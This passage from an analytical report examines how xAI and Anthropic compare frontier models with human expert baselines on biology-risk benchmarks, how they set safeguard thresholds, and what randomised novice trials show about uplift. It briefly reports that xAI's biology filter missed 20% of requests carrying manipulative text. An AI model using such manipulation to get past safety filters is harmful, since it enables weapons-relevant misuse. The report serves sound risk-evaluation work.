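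These conversions assume that an expert's mistakes on the five statements are independent, which may be wrong. A virologist who recognises a problem may judge all five statements correctly, and one who doesn't may have to guess. An expert who fully understood 20% of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest would also score about 22%, but would judge only 60% of the statements correctly. Without the answers to individual statements, we can't tell which pattern fits the experts better.

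Under VCT's marking rule, a colleague who gives four good pieces of advice and one bad one scores zero. Strict marking is defensible because one bad decision can ruin an experiment, but such a colleague is often worth consulting.

The answer key probably lowers the experts' score as well. It reflects the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio found that individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected. A competent virologist can lose the mark by choosing a remedy that works in their own laboratory but the reviewers didn't favour. SecureBio also found a few questions on which AI systems consistently disagreed with the key, so some of its answers may be disputable.

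The 22.1% is thus the average score of individuals marked against a small panel's answers. If the panel answered the same questions together, it would score 100% by definition. SecureBio thinks models do well because their training data contains the views of many specialists, which would make Grok 4 more like a poll of the field than an unusually good virologist. Misuse would be at least as worrying in that case, since a novice could find a poll of specialists more useful than any one of them.

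Grok 4 was also far from the first model to outscore the experts. According to SecureBio, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, about 11 points above the experts' average, yet a quarter of the virologists did better on their own questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them. "Superhuman" suggests a model that beats the best people, and beating the experts' average of 22.1% does not show that. A score of 60% would probably have put Grok 4 above nearly all the virologists if it had answered the same questions, but it did not.

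### Text-only questions against a test with images

xAI gave Grok 4 only the text-only part of VCT. In the original test, 101 questions consist only of text and the other 221 include an image. The experts' 22.1% comes from the test with images.

Leaving out the images probably helped Grok. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 scored 29% on FigQA, a LAB-Bench test of reading figures from biology papers, while human experts scored 77%. Leaving them out also meant that a practical skill went untested, since researchers often have to interpret what they see in a dish or on a gel.

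The mismatch may have exaggerated Grok's lead considerably, but it probably did not create it. If Grok got 60% of the 101 text questions right, it had about 61 correct answers. Matching the experts' 22.1% on all 322 questions would take about 71, so Grok would have needed only ten or eleven more from the 221 image questions, or about 5%. Blind guessing on questions with five statements would give 3%.

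Of the revised test's 279 questions, 107 are text-only, and Reflection AI reports that experts scored 21.1% on those. That is close to their 22.1% on the original test, which suggests that virologists don't find the text questions much easier. The questions changed between versions, so this is only a rough check, but a matched comparison for Grok 4 would probably have looked similar to the published one. Reflection AI warns readers not to treat its text-only results as performance on the complete test, and the same caution applies to Grok's 60%.

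The size of the test matters more for comparing the two versions of Grok than for comparing Grok with experts. On 101 questions, a score of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about ±10 points. The web version's 11-point lead over the API version could be partly luck, particularly as the web version scored three points lower on BioLP-Bench. The 38-point lead over the experts is much too large for luck in Grok's answers to explain.

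### BioLP-Bench: a narrower lead

Grok 4's lead over experts on BioLP-Bench is only 8.6 percentage points for the API version and 5.6 for the web version. The test covers 11 techniques, including DNA sequencing, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model. Test-takers look for one error in each protocol without a list of options, so all-or-nothing marking of several statements can't explain the experts' score of 38.4%.

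The experts' qualifications might explain some of Grok 4's lead. Igor Ivanov, who created the test in 2024, has said he used graduate students because funds were limited. Shanghai AI Lab, which based its warning line for troubleshooting partly on the 38.4% score, says the experts needed at least a bachelor's degree and laboratory experience. Ivanov is unsure whether his experts are comparable to the PhD-level scientists who took ProtocolQA. xAI calls the figure "human expert performance" without saying who the experts were or how many took part. If more experienced biologists scored ten points higher, Grok 4's lead would disappear.

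A model's own score on BioLP-Bench also seems to depend heavily on who runs the test. AI Frontiers reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34%, a little below the experts. Three months later, Shanghai AI Lab reported 45.1% for the same model, well above them. This 11-point difference is larger than Grok 4's lead over the experts. With 800 test cases, chance accounts for only about 3.5 points either way in each score. Differences in prompts, reasoning effort or the AI model that marks the answers could account for the rest.

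Even if the exact threshold is doubtful, the expert score on BioLP-Bench still separates models that can beat it from many that can't, which the WMDP score no longer does. The four models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* scored between 12.5% and 25.0%, far below the experts' 38.4%.

Outscoring the experts does not make Grok 4 a reliable adviser. The API version failed on 53% of the protocols. A beginner who followed its advice would be wrong more often than right, and might alter a step that was fine while leaving the real mistake in place. The experts failed on 62%, so consulting one of them instead would not have been better. An adviser that is right almost half the time is a great help if someone can test a fix in an afternoon, but much less help if each attempt takes weeks and uses up scarce material.

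In the same month, OpenAI came to the opposite conclusion about protocols. Wallace and colleagues wrote that models "fall far short of expert humans" at debugging them. They had compared their models with the 80th-percentile scientist on two other open-ended tests, while xAI had compared Grok with an average score from graduate students. The two companies tested different models, but their choices of test and expert could have produced the disagreement even if the models had been equally good. OpenAI's study used BioLP-Bench to train a version of gpt-oss, not as a test, so a high score from that version would have meant little.

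### From "superhuman" to low risk

In June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of no public information on whether xAI had tested its models for biological risk. Two months later, xAI named biology as its area of highest concern for Grok 4 because the model's abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines". It added that a high score shows a greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". The company judged Grok 4's overall risk of malicious use to be low with its safeguards in place.

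xAI responded to the biology results mainly by adding filters to all its products. The filters cover narrow topics and block detailed information about the steps xAI considers critical to making a biological weapon. This resembles SecureBio's recommendation that public models withhold expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm. xAI added similar filters for chemistry, citing the model's strong knowledge but no expert score. Outscoring experts may have strengthened the case for the biology filters, but xAI evidently didn't require such a comparison before adding a filter.

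xAI is right to separate capability from risk, but its low rating then depends on how well the safeguards work, since the company also states that frontier models significantly lower the barrier to creating biological weapons. It reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even when users tried to trick it. In November 2025, xAI disclosed that the results in earlier model cards had covered only the English prompts by mistake. It also published error rates for a new, more robust filter, which missed 3% of requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20% when the requests included text designed to manipulate it. The August card gave no error rates for the original filters.

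A commentary in AI Frontiers drew a much more alarming conclusion from models' VCT scores. It argues that expertise is scarce, since only a few hundred people have trained in the top virology programmes, and that AI could give hundreds of millions the same skills. It also accuses companies of setting thresholds for concern so high that real virologists would fall below them. On this view, 22.1% is a sensible threshold because virologists who score that low know enough to do serious harm.

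That argument is a strong reply to anyone who dismisses a model for getting 40% of VCT wrong, since a virologist who gets 78% wrong can still run a laboratory. But the virologist also has practical skill, equipment and colleagues, which a chatbot can't pass on to its users. The commentary treats the score as a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability, and its inference from a model's answers to millions of new virologists depends on that assumption.

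The makers of the test claim less. SecureBio points out that VCT does not measure hazardousness as such, because all the methods it covers have everyday beneficial uses. It also partly accepts the objection that a person needs expertise to ask such detailed questions, though it thinks manuals, tutorials and AI models can bring a beginner to that point. Ho and Berg take a middle position. They think a model that beats experts on VCT is especially credible evidence that models could help amateurs, because the test is difficult and focuses on practical know-how, but they remain sceptical of inferring such help from question-and-answer tests.

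In 2026, Reflection AI also gave a low risk rating to a model that far outscored virologists. Its open model Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions, while the experts scored 21.1%. The company rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", partly because comparable open models already had similar abilities. The expert score helped describe how much Beam knew, but the company judged whether that was a concern by comparing Beam with other models.

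### Later Grok cards

xAI kept the comparison with experts and extended it. In September 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described that model's dual-use capabilities as weaker than Grok 4's. The November card for Grok 4.1 added a column of human baselines, as did xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April.

| | Experts (%) | Grok 4 (%) | Grok 4.1 (%) | Grok 4.20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
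| VCT | 22 | 60, later 55 | 61 | 54 |
| BioLP-Bench | 38 | 47 | 37 | not reported |
| ProtocolQA | 79 | 76 | 79 | 79 |
| FigQA | 77 | 29 | 34 | 66 |
| Cloning scenarios | 60 | 45 | 46 | 67 |

Grok 4 looks less impressive on the wider set of tests than it did in August. It trailed the experts on all three parts of LAB-Bench, narrowly on ProtocolQA and by wide margins on figures and cloning. xAI no longer called its models superhuman in biology, and wrote that Grok 4.1 matched or outperformed the human baselines on knowledge and protocol troubleshooting.

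Grok 4.1 scored ten points lower than Grok 4 on BioLP-Bench. Grok 4 was clearly above the experts, and Grok 4.1 was just below them. The drop is hard to explain, since Grok 4.1's scores on the other biology tests stayed the same or rose slightly. If xAI used all 800 cases both times, chance is an unlikely cause. The newer model may have been worse at this task, or the testing may have changed. An evaluator who relied on BioLP-Bench alone would have concluded that Grok 4.1 was the safer model.

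xAI dropped BioLP-Bench from the April 2026 card without giving a reason. It also lowered Grok 4's VCT score from 60% to 55%, again without comment, and did not specify whether this round included the image questions. The written summary doesn't quite match the results, either. It has Grok 4.20 doing worse than humans on the cloning scenarios, where the model scored 67% against their 60%. The November card contained almost the same sentence, and it was correct for Grok 4.1.

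Both cards include a caveat that was missing in August, that the human baselines "likely underestimate the performance of high-context experts" with experience in a question's subject. The caveat is fair for WMDP and perhaps for BioLP-Bench, but it applies less obviously to VCT, where the virologists chose their own areas. The marking rule and the panel's answer key are stronger reasons to distrust a direct reading of VCT's 22%.

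xAI has kept VCT in its testing. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has sections on VCT, WMDP and LAB-Bench, and adds the open-ended version of ProtocolQA.

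## Claude, 2025 to 2026: decisions after expert scores were passed

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Claude 4 Sonnet in Shanghai AI Lab's tables). Both models scored above the virologists' 22.1% on VCT, but Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards only for Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives thresholds for most of its biology tests, so readers can check how much the expert scores influenced that decision.

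Anthropic grades its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). A model needs ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-4 concerned substantial help for moderately resourced state weapons programmes, though Anthropic still considered its work on that level preliminary.

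### Rule-out and rule-in thresholds

A rule-out threshold is a score below which Anthropic is willing to say that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and a rule-in threshold is a higher score above which it concludes that the model has it. Rule-in tests require reliable performance and usually involve trials with people. They are harder to run, and most of Anthropic's tests in 2025 were rule-out tests. Its long virology tasks had both thresholds. A score below 50% ruled the capability out, a score above 80% ruled it in, and anything in between required further evaluation.

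Crossing a rule-out threshold is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A cautious evaluator sets the threshold low enough that hardly any dangerous model would score below it, so many harmless models will score above it. The evaluator needs other evidence to tell which of the models above the threshold are dangerous.

### The thresholds for Claude Opus 4

Six of the biology tests had a published threshold, and three of those thresholds came from human experts.

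| Test | Threshold | Basis | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% | Experts' average | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | Experts' answers | 17 | 17 |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Experts' averages | Reached on three | Close on three |
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | Anthropic's threat analysis | 2.53× | 1.70× |
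| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | Fixed percentages | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Evading DNA order screening | One complete, working design that evades several screening methods | Fixed level of success | Not reached | Not reached |

The three expert thresholds are not equally strict. On VCT, a model only had to equal the average virologist. On the weapons questions, it had to match or beat people with relevant PhDs on more than 80% of the 33 questions. If ties were rare, a model exactly as good as the experts would beat them on about half, or 16 or 17 questions. Opus 4 beat them on 17. Anthropic described this as "well below the threshold of concern", but the same level of ability would have reached the threshold on VCT. Anthropic also considers the result unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. Two older Claude models had each scored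 18.

The LAB-Bench threshold required human-level scores on all four parts. Opus 4 equalled or beat the humans on protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, but scored far below them on reading figures, so it did not meet the threshold.

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio, or uplift, of about 2.5. Ho and Berg point out that an uplift of 5, the upper threshold, would have required a score of 125%. If the scale ends at 100%, no model could have reached that threshold in this trial.

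Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem. Raw uplift could mean the difference between the two groups' scores, or that difference divided by the score of the group with the model, which Ho and Berg think is arguably what Anthropic calculated. Under either definition, a model could reach 0.8 only if the internet group scored 20% or less. Only the lower threshold, an uplift of 2.8, could have made a difference. With the internet group at 25%, it corresponds to a score of 70%, seven points above what people achieved with Opus 4.

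For ASL-4, Anthropic used six computational biology tasks, with lower and upper bounds that outside specialists helped choose. Every Claude model it tested scored clearly below the lower bound on four of them. Anthropic also asked questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, but set no clear threshold because it did not know what score would be worrying. No human baseline existed for these questions. SecureBio's researchers expected experts to score about 10%, and Opus 4 averaged 45%. If Anthropic had used that guess as its threshold, Opus 4 would have scored more than four times the threshold, although a specialist who questioned the model for two days thought it unlikely to help experts to a substantially concerning degree.

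### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3

None of the expert thresholds separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. Both models passed the VCT threshold, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already done under the looser ASL-2 safeguards. Both beat the experts on 17 weapons questions, and neither reached human level on all four parts of LAB-Bench.

The models differed more in the planning trial and the long virology tasks. Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the models. They noted a substantially increased risk in parts of the process with Opus 4, while Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to add to the harm. Several outside testers thought Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried before.

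Anthropic used judgment in applying even these thresholds. Opus 4's uplift was in the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic judged it close enough to the limit that it could not rule out ASL-3. Sonnet 4 scored above the 50% rule-out threshold on both virology tasks, but Anthropic ruled out ASL-3 for it because of the other evidence. Opus 4 passed the 80% rule-in threshold on one virology task, but Anthropic did not conclude that it had definitely reached ASL-3.

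Treating Opus 4's results this way is reasonable. The planning trial was small, and Anthropic reports a range of ±13 points around each group's average. If these are 95% margins, then by a rough calculation the uplift could be anywhere between 1.4 and 4.4, so the trial could not show that the true uplift was below 2.8.

The virology scores gave the model credit for repeated attempts, which is some way from the consistent performance a rule-in test is supposed to demand. The 83% was the best of five attempts. The 72% on the other task was a "pass@5" score, which normally means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 22.5% of the time will reach

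1 − (1 − 0.225)⁵ = 72%

An attacker who can't recognise the successful attempt would get much less help than the 72% suggests.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy made the final decision. Their evidence included the highest scores from any version of the model during training, which made it harder to overlook a capability. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but it activated the safeguards provisionally because it could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. A company that waited for proof that the model had crossed the threshold would release it with weaker safeguards in the meantime.

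Ho and Berg think the decision was largely justified. In their view, the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but made it too plausible to rule out. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no clear thresholds for their individual biology tests, so Anthropic had at least given critics something to examine.

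Outsiders still had to take much of Anthropic's reasoning on trust, including the grading rubric for the planning trial and the threat analysis behind its thresholds. Ho and Berg note that companies may have an incentive to underreport dangerous capabilities because safeguards are a burden. This is more of a concern for Sonnet 4, where Anthropic's judgement led to weaker safeguards, than for Opus 4, where it led to stricter ones.

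### Low scores, high scores and weak elicitation

Ho and Berg consider a low score on a biology benchmark a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score highly ambiguous. The same asymmetry supports Anthropic's use of rule-out tests. It follows from how often dangerous and harmless models would each do well on a test. Let D mean that a model could significantly help a novice make a weapon. The probability of D after a high score is

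P(D | high) = P(high | D) × P(D) / [P(high | D) × P(D) + P(high | not D) × P(not D)]

When a test measures facts but the difficulty lies in using them, many harmless models score high, so a high score is ambiguous. A low score is still reassuring if dangerous models rarely get one. The figures below are invented and assume that an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous.

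| | Strong elicitation (%) | Weak elicitation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that score high | 95 | 50 |
| Harmless models that score high | 60 | 40 |
| Probability of danger after a high score | 28 | 24 |
| Probability of danger after a low score | 3 | 17 |

With strong elicitation, a low score cuts the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 3%, while a high score raises it only to 28%. With weak elicitation, a low score cuts it only to 17%, because half of the dangerous models also score low. A low score is therefore much more reassuring when elicitation is strong. A high score leaves it unclear whether the model is dangerous, but it is good evidence of ability even with weak elicitation, since a model that beats experts without tools is unlikely to do worse with them.

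Anthropic took elicitation seriously in most tests. It used versions of the models without safeguards where it could, let them reason at length, and improved its prompts after studying failures. But it gave the models no search or bioinformatics tools on LAB-Bench, where tools can matter, as they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the DNA sequence questions. Opus 4 missed the LAB-Bench threshold only because of its figure reading, and a run without tools can't show whether better elicitation would have closed that gap. The result is weak evidence that Opus 4 lacked expert-level skills.

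Scores also depend on the number of attempts. On the questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but it scored 81% when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not verify which answers were correct. That argument is convincing for novices but less convincing for ASL-4, which concerned state programmes, because their specialists might recognise a good answer or test several in a laboratory.

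Once every new model exceeds a rule-out threshold, the test can no longer provide reassurance. Anthropic called VCT saturated because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. The disagreement is partly about the test's purpose. VCT could no longer rule out danger using the experts' score of 22.1% as the threshold, but it could still show which models were better at virology.

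*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, September 2025) reported that Claude's VCT score had risen from below the experts' to comfortably above it within a year. Anthropic found this impressive because the virologists had answered questions in their own specialities, but it did not think a quiz score was enough to judge the risk. It wanted tests that involved real people, resembled the threat and compared the model with the internet, the most accessible alternative. By that standard, a novice's score without the model matters more than an expert's.

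### From ASL-3 to CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under the ASL-3 standard in February 2026 and adopted a new version of its safety policy the same month. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, this version puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new policy. It had saturated many of the concrete tests, so the company depended more on judgement.

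The new policy has two categories for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of summaries, defines CB-1 in almost the same words as the old ASL-3 threshold, but limits it to chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-1 covers known weapons, and Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed its threshold.

In September 2026, Anthropic described the threshold for CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, as "functionally replacing rare expert talent". To meet it, a model would have to do the job of a scarce specialist in a weapons project, including deciding which ideas are worth pursuing, so outscoring experts on a question test would not be enough.

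Replacing an expert is also different from helping one. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic had described ASL-4 as substantial help for state programmes with moderate resources, including by speeding up work on existing processes. Mythos 5 might well have met that description, so the 2026 judgment may have depended as much on Anthropic's choice of definition as on the model's abilities.

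The definition has also changed since Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the policy. A "not CB-2" verdict from June may therefore not mean exactly the same thing as one from September.

### Comparing Claude with earlier versions of Claude

Anthropic often judges a new model by comparing it with an older one. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance beyond its most capable model. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, describes the model as only modestly different from Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses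 that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1.

Comparing a new model with an older one avoids some problems of expert baselines. The company can run both models on the same questions with the same tools, and the result doesn't depend on a small group of specialists. But if Anthropic was wrong to place the older model, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2, it was probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too.

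Small improvements from one model to the next can also add up, so that the fifth model is much better than the first. In 2025, when Anthropic compared Opus 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the questions about engineering organisms, it warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. It refused to treat the result as a strong reason to rule out ASL-4. A fixed human baseline does not change with each new model, which is its main advantage over a comparison with the previous model.

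Anthropic's safeguards have changed more than its verdicts on whether models cross its thresholds. In 2025, the ASL-3 filters blocked a narrow class of harmful biological information. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, although it had judged that the model did not cross CB-2. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that skilled attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic evidently tightens safeguards even when it judges that a model is below CB-2, so a mistaken verdict would do less harm than if the safeguards depended on it alone.

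### Outside criticism of the Mythos 5.1 decision

Independent reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but they criticised how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. The conclusion depended mostly on specialists who worked with the model and found that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and a realistic sense of its own reliability. The reviewers thought fewer than ten experts might have been involved, with only three assessing the model's help with chemical weapons.

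Three specialists are a small sample, as were the two biologists behind the WMDP baseline. They can describe a model's failures in detail, but three others might have worked with it differently and found fewer. The decision also depends on slow work by people who are hard to recruit, and the reviewers doubted that such evaluations could keep up with faster model development. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026.

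That test asks for the design of RNA sequences and still compares models directly with people. The human participants had two to three hours. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the people had received two to ten times as many resources, based on about $50 for the tokens and wages of $150 to $250 an hour for suitable scientists. Tokens and wages alone give a ratio of 6 (two hours at $150) to 15 (three hours at $250), and the cost of the model's processor lowers it.

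Equal spending would make the comparison fairer, but it would not settle whether the model is dangerous, because a well-funded attacker could spend far more than $50. For a rule-out test, knowing how the score changes as the token allowance grows would be more useful. If the score levels off well below the level of concern, the low result is reassuring. If it is still rising at one million tokens, it reflects the token limit as well as the model's ability. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the allowance, publish results at several allowances or justify the limit.

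They also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it had given third parties a version similar to the final Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, such as autonomous behaviour. Much of the CB-2 evidence consists of specialists' opinions and confidential results, so the public can't check it. An outside assessor with access to the confidential material could state publicly whether the evidence supports the verdict.

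### Mythos 5.2 and the remaining human comparisons

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again judged that it fell short of CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the same underlying model is available to the public as Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

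The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which people, including expert teams, worked with the model on two scenarios. One concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Graders then rated the reports. The exercise measured the model's contribution in several ways:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
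- Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario, thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No report on any model so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

This exercise had 16 participants in each scenario, so its results depend less on a few people than the reviewers feared for Mythos 5.1. But the time estimates are still opinions, because nobody timed a comparable team doing the same task without the model. The estimate of 15 days also reflects quality as well as speed, because a more ambitious report takes longer to reproduce.

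The rise from 8.4 to 15 days is almost 80%, which looks large for a model that Mowshowitz regards as a modest improvement. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses. Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were barely relevant to the problem and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. It was very good at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

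Whether such weaknesses rule out CB-2 depends on who is using the model. A team with an experienced scientist can discard the bad ideas and keep the time saved, but a team without one can't, because it would be relying on the model for judgement the model lacks. Anthropic's reasoning therefore fits the definition of CB-2, which concerns replacing scarce experts. It is less reassuring about a state programme that already employs such experts.

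Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to specify what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that the method would give advance warning if someone found a way around the models' typical failures. Anthropic had published both the threshold and the internet group's score, so in 2025 Ho and Berg could question whether a fivefold uplift made sense. Without a threshold for feasibility, critics can't tell how close a score of 3 out of 10 is to CB-2.

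## Trials with people: does a model that beats experts help novices?

A model's score above an expert baseline is a sign of danger only if people can do more with the model than without it. A novice has to get good answers from the model and then turn them into experiments that work. In February 2026, two research teams published studies of novices using models that had already outscored experts on biology tests. One team studied the answers novices gave on a screen, and the other studied their work in a laboratory.

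### Eight weeks in the laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had been short or had involved at most ten people.

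Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three of the cell-growing, cloning and virus-production tasks.

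Staff gave participants safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

The group with models could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off. These included o3, which had scored almost twice the virologists' average on VCT. The researchers blocked the internet group from using AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models before random assignment. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial, but the blind assessment and advance registration left little room for a funder to influence the result.

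### Why nine completions settle little

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the model group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, the rate with models could plausibly be anything from 1.6% to 17%. If two more people in the model group had finished, its completion rate would have been the higher one, at 7.8% compared with 6.6%.

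Hong and colleagues expected completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The researchers calculated that about 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting the difference they expected. But only 6.6% of the internet group finished, which made the trial too small. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, to a rate of about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of producing a significant result. The confidence interval still includes the improvement the researchers planned for, a ratio of 2.1 (40.4/18.8). The main result therefore doesn't show that models were useless, or even that they helped less than expected.

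More people succeeded at the individual tasks. The published ratios and differences imply these success rates:

| Task | Internet only (%) | With models (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6 | 81.8 | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55.3 | 68.8 | 1.25 |
| Cloning | 18.4 | 15.6 | 0.85 |
| Producing virus | 11.8 | 18.2 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6 | 10.4 | 1.58 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so this result could be due to chance. Participants also chose which tasks to attempt, and could only try to produce the virus after they had grown cells successfully, so the ratio for a single task does not isolate the effect of the models.

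After seeing these results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people, and it uses tasks with many successes to improve the estimates for tasks with few. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with language models is 1.42 times the rate without them. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability of any benefit is 85.5%.

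This is a better estimate of the average effect than one based on nine completions, but it depends on the tasks being similar enough that results on one are evidence about the others. For the core sequence, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the statistical model estimates 1.32 because it takes into account the better results on other tasks. Cloning doesn't fit that pattern well. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, knowing that the planned one had been inconclusive. The upper limit is probably the most useful result. Mid-2025 models are unlikely to have tripled the success of novices like these on tasks like these.

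The models' clearest benefit was in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of people with models than without reached every step except the last step of cloning. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Such a head start could help an attacker who has more than eight weeks, even if it did not raise completion rates within the trial.

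### Better answers on a screen

Zhang and colleagues, a team from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets of biology problems. Ten of them, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had a technical background and could program in Python, typically worked on one longer computer task each, with or without models. The longest task took up to 13 hours.

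Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large improvement of about 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in the two groups.

Four of the eight sets had expert scores, and novices with models beat the experts on three of those four. The table gives the results for three tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The margins are rough estimates that assume one answer per question.

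| Test | Questions used | Novices with models (%) | 95% margin | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 27.7 | ± 11 | 22.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 41.3 | ± 15 | 31.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 25.3 | ± 13 | 32.5 |

All three expert scores fall within the margins of error for novices using models. This would still be true if two people had answered every question, narrowing the margins to about ±8, ±11 and ±10. The evidence that models brought novices roughly level with experts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that models took them past experts. The gain over using the internet without models is far clearer, because novices without models scored 5.1% on the virology test and 10.4% on the pathogen test.

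The novices also had up to 90 minutes for each question in these tests, while the experts had 15 to 30. Experts with 90 minutes might have scored higher. Extra time alone did little for novices, though, since those without models had the same limit and did barely better than guessing on the virology test.

Novices with models scored much lower than models working alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with models. On the full virology test, o3 alone had beaten the experts by about 22 points, but novices who could use o3 and several other models beat them by less than six. Most novices checked the models' answers in some way, which is generally sensible but can lead a novice to reject a correct answer. Novices with models were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of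 the time.

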